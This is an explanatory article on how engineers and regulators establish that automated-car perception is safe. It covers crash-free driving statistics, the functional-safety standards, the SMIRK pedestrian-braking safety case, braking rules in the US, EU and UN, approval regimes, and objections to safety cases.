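An automated car that had one severe crash per million hours would be about eight times as safe as human drivers on German motorways. It would take too long to show this by driving alone before the car goes on sale, so engineers also use track tests, simulation and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators check parts of this work, but their tests can detect only error rates far above what is acceptable for a driverless car.

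### Why driving alone is not enough

If severe crashes happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need enough crash-free driving to push this probability down to 5%:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁶, T is about 3 million hours, or 300 million km at 100 km/h. One severe crash during testing raises T to about 4.7 million hours. A human driver has one severe crash in about 130,000 hours, so even showing that the car is no worse takes 390,000 crash-free hours, or 39 million km.

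A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 12 hours a day, would reach 3 million hours in 250 days. A company can therefore collect this evidence once it has a large fleet, but not while it is still seeking permission to launch one.

A software update may fix one error and introduce another, so hours driven with the old version don't strictly count as evidence of the new one's safety. An operator that updated its cars every six weeks would need about 6,000 taxis to drive 3 million hours with each version. In practice, most of the software's behaviour carries over, and engineers can run recorded drives through the new version to see where its decisions differ. But the recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to those decisions.

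A large total of driving hours can also include little driving in a rare condition. If fog makes up 1% of driving, 3 million hours include only 30,000 hours of fog. If the car doesn't crash in those hours, engineers can say only that it crashes less than once in 10,000 hours of fog.

### Standards for a detector that has no fault

Suppose a camera detector misses a wooden box because the box is almost the same colour as the road. The camera works, the program contains no bug, and the network calculates exactly what it learned to calculate. Four documents divide up the ways in which the car could hit the box:

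| Document | Current edition | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | second, 2018 | faults in electronics and software | a loose camera cable |
| ISO 21448 | first, 2022 | danger without any fault | a box with too little contrast |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | first, 2024 | machine learning in road vehicles | training images without boxes |
| UL 4600 | third, 2023 | the safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | no argument about debris at all |

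Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and by how well the driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be, and for the worst hazards it limits dangerous random hardware failures to about one per 100 million hours of operation. This limit doesn't cover obstacles that the detector misses while its hardware is working normally.

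ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers dangers from systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous error, such as low sun or a grey box on grey asphalt. They then test the system in these known conditions and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system or restrict the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is designed to operate. The manufacturer has to set and justify its own limit for the remaining risk. The standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

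ISO/PAS 8800 applies both approaches to learned components and covers the choice of training data and the monitoring of the network after sale. A PAS is a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, lists the topics that an autonomous vehicle's safety case must address and calls for independent assessment.

None of the four sets a maximum miss rate for a detector. The engineers have to choose one and defend it.

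### A published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole safety argument for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that exists only in a simulator. The code and data are also public. The team came from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies.

SMIRK uses one camera and a radar. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. A second network, the anomaly detector, compares the part of the image outlined by YOLOv5 with the training images. If that part differs too much from them, the car doesn't brake. The safety case covers only the camera part, so it assumes that the radar has already detected the pedestrian.

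The SMIRK team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages produce 34 documents. Engineers define the scope of the argument, translate the car's safety requirement into requirements for the network, and show that the data meet them. They then train the network, have it tested on images not used in its development, and finally test the complete system. At each stage they write down a claim and the evidence for it. For SMIRK, engineers who hadn't helped develop the network tested it on the unused images.

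The operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe, but the driver can still brake. Braking for nothing is also potentially fatal, and they judged that the driver could do almost nothing about it. They set these limits, among others:

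- The network must correctly detect pedestrians within 80 m at a rate of at least 93%, and it may miss at most 7% within 50 m.
- False alarms may occur in at most one image in 1,000.
- In 99% of all sequences of five images, it may miss the pedestrian at most once.

The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation based on an acceptable number of crashes. The team checked that SMIRK could reach it.

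All the images came from the simulator, which provided eight human figures. The team trained the network on three of them and kept three others, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for the independent test. That test used 208,884 images, but they show only these three figures, in scenery that hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The table gives the main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
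|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone raised too many false alarms, partly because it mistook simulated pyramids for people. The anomaly detector solved this problem but caused more missed detections. Within 80 m, it removed 307 false alarms and added 2,762 missed detections, about nine for each false alarm removed. The system then failed the third requirement as originally worded, which allows failures in 1% of sequences. The results pass only because the test report uses a limit of 3%.

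About 92% of the added misses were images of the construction worker, who was not in the anomaly detector's training data. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK permanently treats it as an anomaly, so one wrong rejection lasts for the whole approach. In the IIHS track tests, two production cars had a similar weakness with reflective clothing.

In the full simulation, the car still stopped in time for the worker in all four scenarios that included him. The team tested 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car avoided a collision in 23 of them. In both collisions, the pedestrian started no more than 20 m away. In one, the car was doing 58 km/h when it hit a woman running towards it. Braking at 8 m/s² after half a second would have cut the impact speed to about 39 km/h, so the brakes must have acted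 later. In 13 other scenarios with simple shapes, the car never braked for the shapes.

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle and that they haven't analysed how well their safety argument would apply to one. They also point out that simulated roads contain few things that a network could mistake for a person, so the false-alarm results are hard to transfer to real roads. All the simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the system's results. The safety case took a two-year project to produce and supports only a modest claim about a very simple simulated environment.

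### A target derived from a failure budget

Aviation engineers usually start from an acceptable failure rate and work down to each part. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a learned detector, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

Aviation guidance allows a failure with minor effects once in 1,000 flight hours. The effects count as minor here because pilots also watch for the signs. An analysis of everything that could cause the failure assigns the sign detector a share of this allowed failure rate. After allowing for an average of two signs per flight, that share is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

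The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s. A pilot who reacts after 3 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 66 m to stop, and the camera has to detect the sign from at most 85 m. That leaves about 1.2 seconds, in which the detector processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if the detector fails in seven or more. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula from the stopped-car example applies here. The probability of missing the sign equals the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when the chance of a miss in each image, p, is 0.124. Pai sets the limit at p = 0.1, which leaves some margin by lowering the probability of missing the sign to 5 × 10⁻⁵. To check that the true miss rate is close enough to the measured one, testers would need at least 26,393 independent images.

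The limit is this lenient only because it assumes that misses in different images are independent, as in the stopped-car calculation. A detector that missed the same one sign in ten in every image and always found the others would also meet the limit, but it would fail 500 times as often as the budget allows.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on real image sequences. This works only if testers check the overall limit as well as the miss rate per image. By the rule of three, checking the overall limit takes 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

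Despite this gap, the aviation target has an advantage over SMIRK's because it is linked to a crash rate. Anyone who thinks one missed sign in 5,000 is too many can change the budget and recalculate the detector's limit. SMIRK's 7% has no such link. The ISCaP method tries to build one for cars.

### The US braking rule

Legal tests take another approach and check what the complete car does on a track. FMVSS 127, the US standard for AEB, applies to cars and light trucks. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, AEB must work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and up to 73 km/h for pedestrians. The track tests stop at lower speeds:

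| Test | Test speed | Driver brakes too? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 10–80 km/h | no |
| Stationary vehicle | 70–100 km/h | yes |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | no |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 70–100 km/h | yes |
| Vehicle braking, 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | both variants |
| Pedestrian, by day and in the dark | 10–65 km/h, depending on the scenario | no |
| Steel plate or gap between parked cars | 80 km/h | both variants |

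The car must not touch the target, a stationary vehicle. The tester may choose any speed within a range, so a manufacturer can't tune the system to a few known speeds. A car travelling at 80 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second needs 42 m to stop, so the system has to confirm the stationary vehicle at least that far ahead.

Night testing matters because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA. In the night tests, ambient light must not exceed 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon, and the car uses its low beams in some runs and its high beams in others. The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, a maker of test equipment, describes pedestrian tests with adults and a child crossing the road, a person standing in the lane and a person walking along it.

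Two tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, 2.4 × 3.7 m and 25 mm thick. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The plate mainly tests radar, because it returns a strong echo but looks like a flat dark patch to a camera. Shadows and bridges are more likely to cause false alarms in a camera system, but the rule doesn't include a shadow test and keeps overhead structures off the test track.

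The test conditions exclude much of what makes detection difficult. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, there is no rain or fog, and testers avoid driving towards a low sun. They run the vehicle tests only by day, although NHTSA found that about half of fatal rear-end crashes happen outside daylight. The targets are a dummy car and dummy pedestrians, so a system that never detects a box or an overturned lorry could pass every test.

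One requirement outside the tests concerns poor visibility. The system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including those caused by a blocked sensor, and warn the driver if it can no longer perform as the rule requires. This is similar to the degradation warning NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars, but the rule explicitly mentions only sensor obstruction, not fog or glare.

The rule's future is uncertain. Harris, Cheatum and Brown recount its history in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). Congress ordered an AEB standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. Carmakers asked for changes. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian, but left the rest largely unchanged. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, asked a federal appeals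 court to review the rule. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reconsiders the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems still struggle at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In 2024 the agency had justified the rule partly by pointing to 2019 and 2020 models, many of which repeatedly avoided the targets at higher speeds than its earlier tests required. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely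 on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The new date is only a proposal, and the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is formally published. As of early December 2026, the 2029 deadline is still the law.

### European tests

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply, requires a car to brake automatically in time to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h. Between that speed and 60 km/h, the car only has to slow down by a set amount before the impact. The pedestrian tests take place in daylight. The EU has required all new cars to brake automatically for other vehicles since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

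The UN regulation also lets testers repeat a failed run, and it allows up to 10% of the runs in the vehicle and pedestrian tests to fail. This is realistic for a learned detector, but a car can therefore pass even if it misses a pedestrian in about one run out of ten under ideal conditions.

Euro NCAP awards cars points for safety, and manufacturers compete for the best rating, but it cannot ban a car. It tests how cars respond to other vehicles at speeds up to about 80 km/h and to pedestrians at up to about 60 km/h. Some tests take place in darkness, and in one a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The manufacturer predicts how its car will perform over a grid of speeds, and the testers check a sample. A car that does worse than predicted loses points across the grid, so manufacturers have a reason to report weak spots honestly.

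### What a few track runs can show

If a car passes 100 runs without a failure, then by the rule of three its true failure rate is probably below 3%. Suppose that once every 100 hours, a driverless car has to brake hard to avoid a severe crash. To have such a crash less than once in a million hours, it must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of these situations. Showing this would take 30,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours on the track.

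These runs would also need to vary as much as real situations do. Thirty thousand runs towards the same dummy on the same dry track would mostly repeat one measurement. A detector that fails on one pedestrian in 1,000 because of unusual clothing would pass every run if the dummy wore a plain shirt.

An AEB system with an attentive driver needs fewer test runs. If the driver would prevent 95% of the crashes anyway, the system can fail 20 times as often for the same crash rate, and 1,500 varied runs would be enough. That is still far more than any regulator carries out.

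Track tests are good at finding frequent failures. In a handful of runs, the IIHS showed that two popular cars usually hit a pedestrian dummy in the dark, a problem that average crash statistics had not revealed. Failing a test is strong evidence against a system, but passing shows only that the system has no major weakness in the situations tested.

### Permission to drive without a driver

Authorities that approve driverless cars can't rely on a driver to make up for missed detections. Their rules differ mainly in who checks the safety evidence and when.

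In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard tests how well a driverless car detects obstacles. NHTSA acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls such as the one at Zoox. Some states, including California, require permits. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A car without pedals depends entirely on its own perception, so the proposal would remove the human backup before the government has set any requirement for obstacle detection.

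The European Union requires approval before sale. Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, provides for an audit of the manufacturer's safety case, track and road tests, and incident reports after launch. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation as a guide. Confirming by driving that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. The regulation also limited each type of vehicle to 1,500 a year, and 1,500 cars driving 12 hours a day would need more than four years to reach 30 million hours.

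UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum detection distance for systems that steer and brake by themselves on motorways but can ask the driver to take over. The minimum rises from 46 m at 60 km/h to 150 m at 130 km/h, where the wet-road stopping distance is 148 m. The manufacturer must also deal with conditions that shorten the detection range, for example by lowering the speed. The Tesla crashes in fog and glare suggest how useful such a rule could be. But the regulation doesn't limit how often the system may miss an obstacle within the required distance.

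Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how the car drives. The government planned to have the full system in force in 2027. The Act sets no error rates, so the level of proof required depends on the detailed rules and the people who apply them.

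China has allowed automated cars step by step, through local permits and pilot schemes. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two models that may drive themselves with a driver on standby. It limited one to 50 km/h and the other to 80 km/h, on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. A low speed limit helps allow for weak perception because the car needs less distance to stop. On a wet road, it needs about 26 m from 50 km/h and 60 m from 80 km/h.

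### Objections to safety cases

Critics object that test data never fully represent the road. SMIRK's three test figures are an extreme case, but even a company with millions of real images has few of an overturned lorry at dusk. Defenders reply that a safety case has to cover only the stated operating conditions, and that engineers can check the data against a list of those conditions and add a runtime monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. These measures help, but narrow conditions make a system less useful, and a monitor can reject a person as unfamiliar, as SMIRK's did with a construction worker.

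Engineers can't list hazards that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how often new ones will appear. Suppose a test fleet records dangerous situations for 100,000 hours and sorts them by cause, and 20 of the causes turn up only once. Statisticians can use the number of one-off causes to estimate how often a new cause will appear, in this case about once every 5,000 hours. Most of these new causes won't lead to a crash, but at that rate it is too early to claim no more than one severe crash per million hours. The estimate works only if somebody notices the dangerous situations, and a missed detection that happens to do no harm is easy to overlook.

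The most difficult objection concerns confidence in the argument itself. Suppose a safety case concludes that a car will have one severe crash in a million hours, and there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the true rate is one in 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or one crash in about 91,000 hours, which is worse than the human figure of 130,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

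Test driving can remove much of this doubt without proving the whole claim. If the true rate were one crash in 1,000 hours, the chance of driving 10,000 hours without one would be about 1 in 22,000. After 10,000 crash-free hours, the possibility of such a serious mistake adds almost nothing to the expected rate. A smaller mistake, with a true rate of one crash in 10,000 hours, takes about 50,000 crash-free hours to rule out with similar effect. A test fleet can drive 50,000 hours before launch, but not 3 million. The safety argument still has to support the rest of the claim, and the test drives have to include the conditions in which the car will later operate.

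The 1% is still a judgement, and the people who wrote the argument are badly placed to make it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight and crashed in 2006, an official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe. Independent assessors are the usual remedy, but they need to know who vouches for what. Borg and colleagues largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what to SMIRK because the companies were so worried about liability, and accept that this weakens their work.
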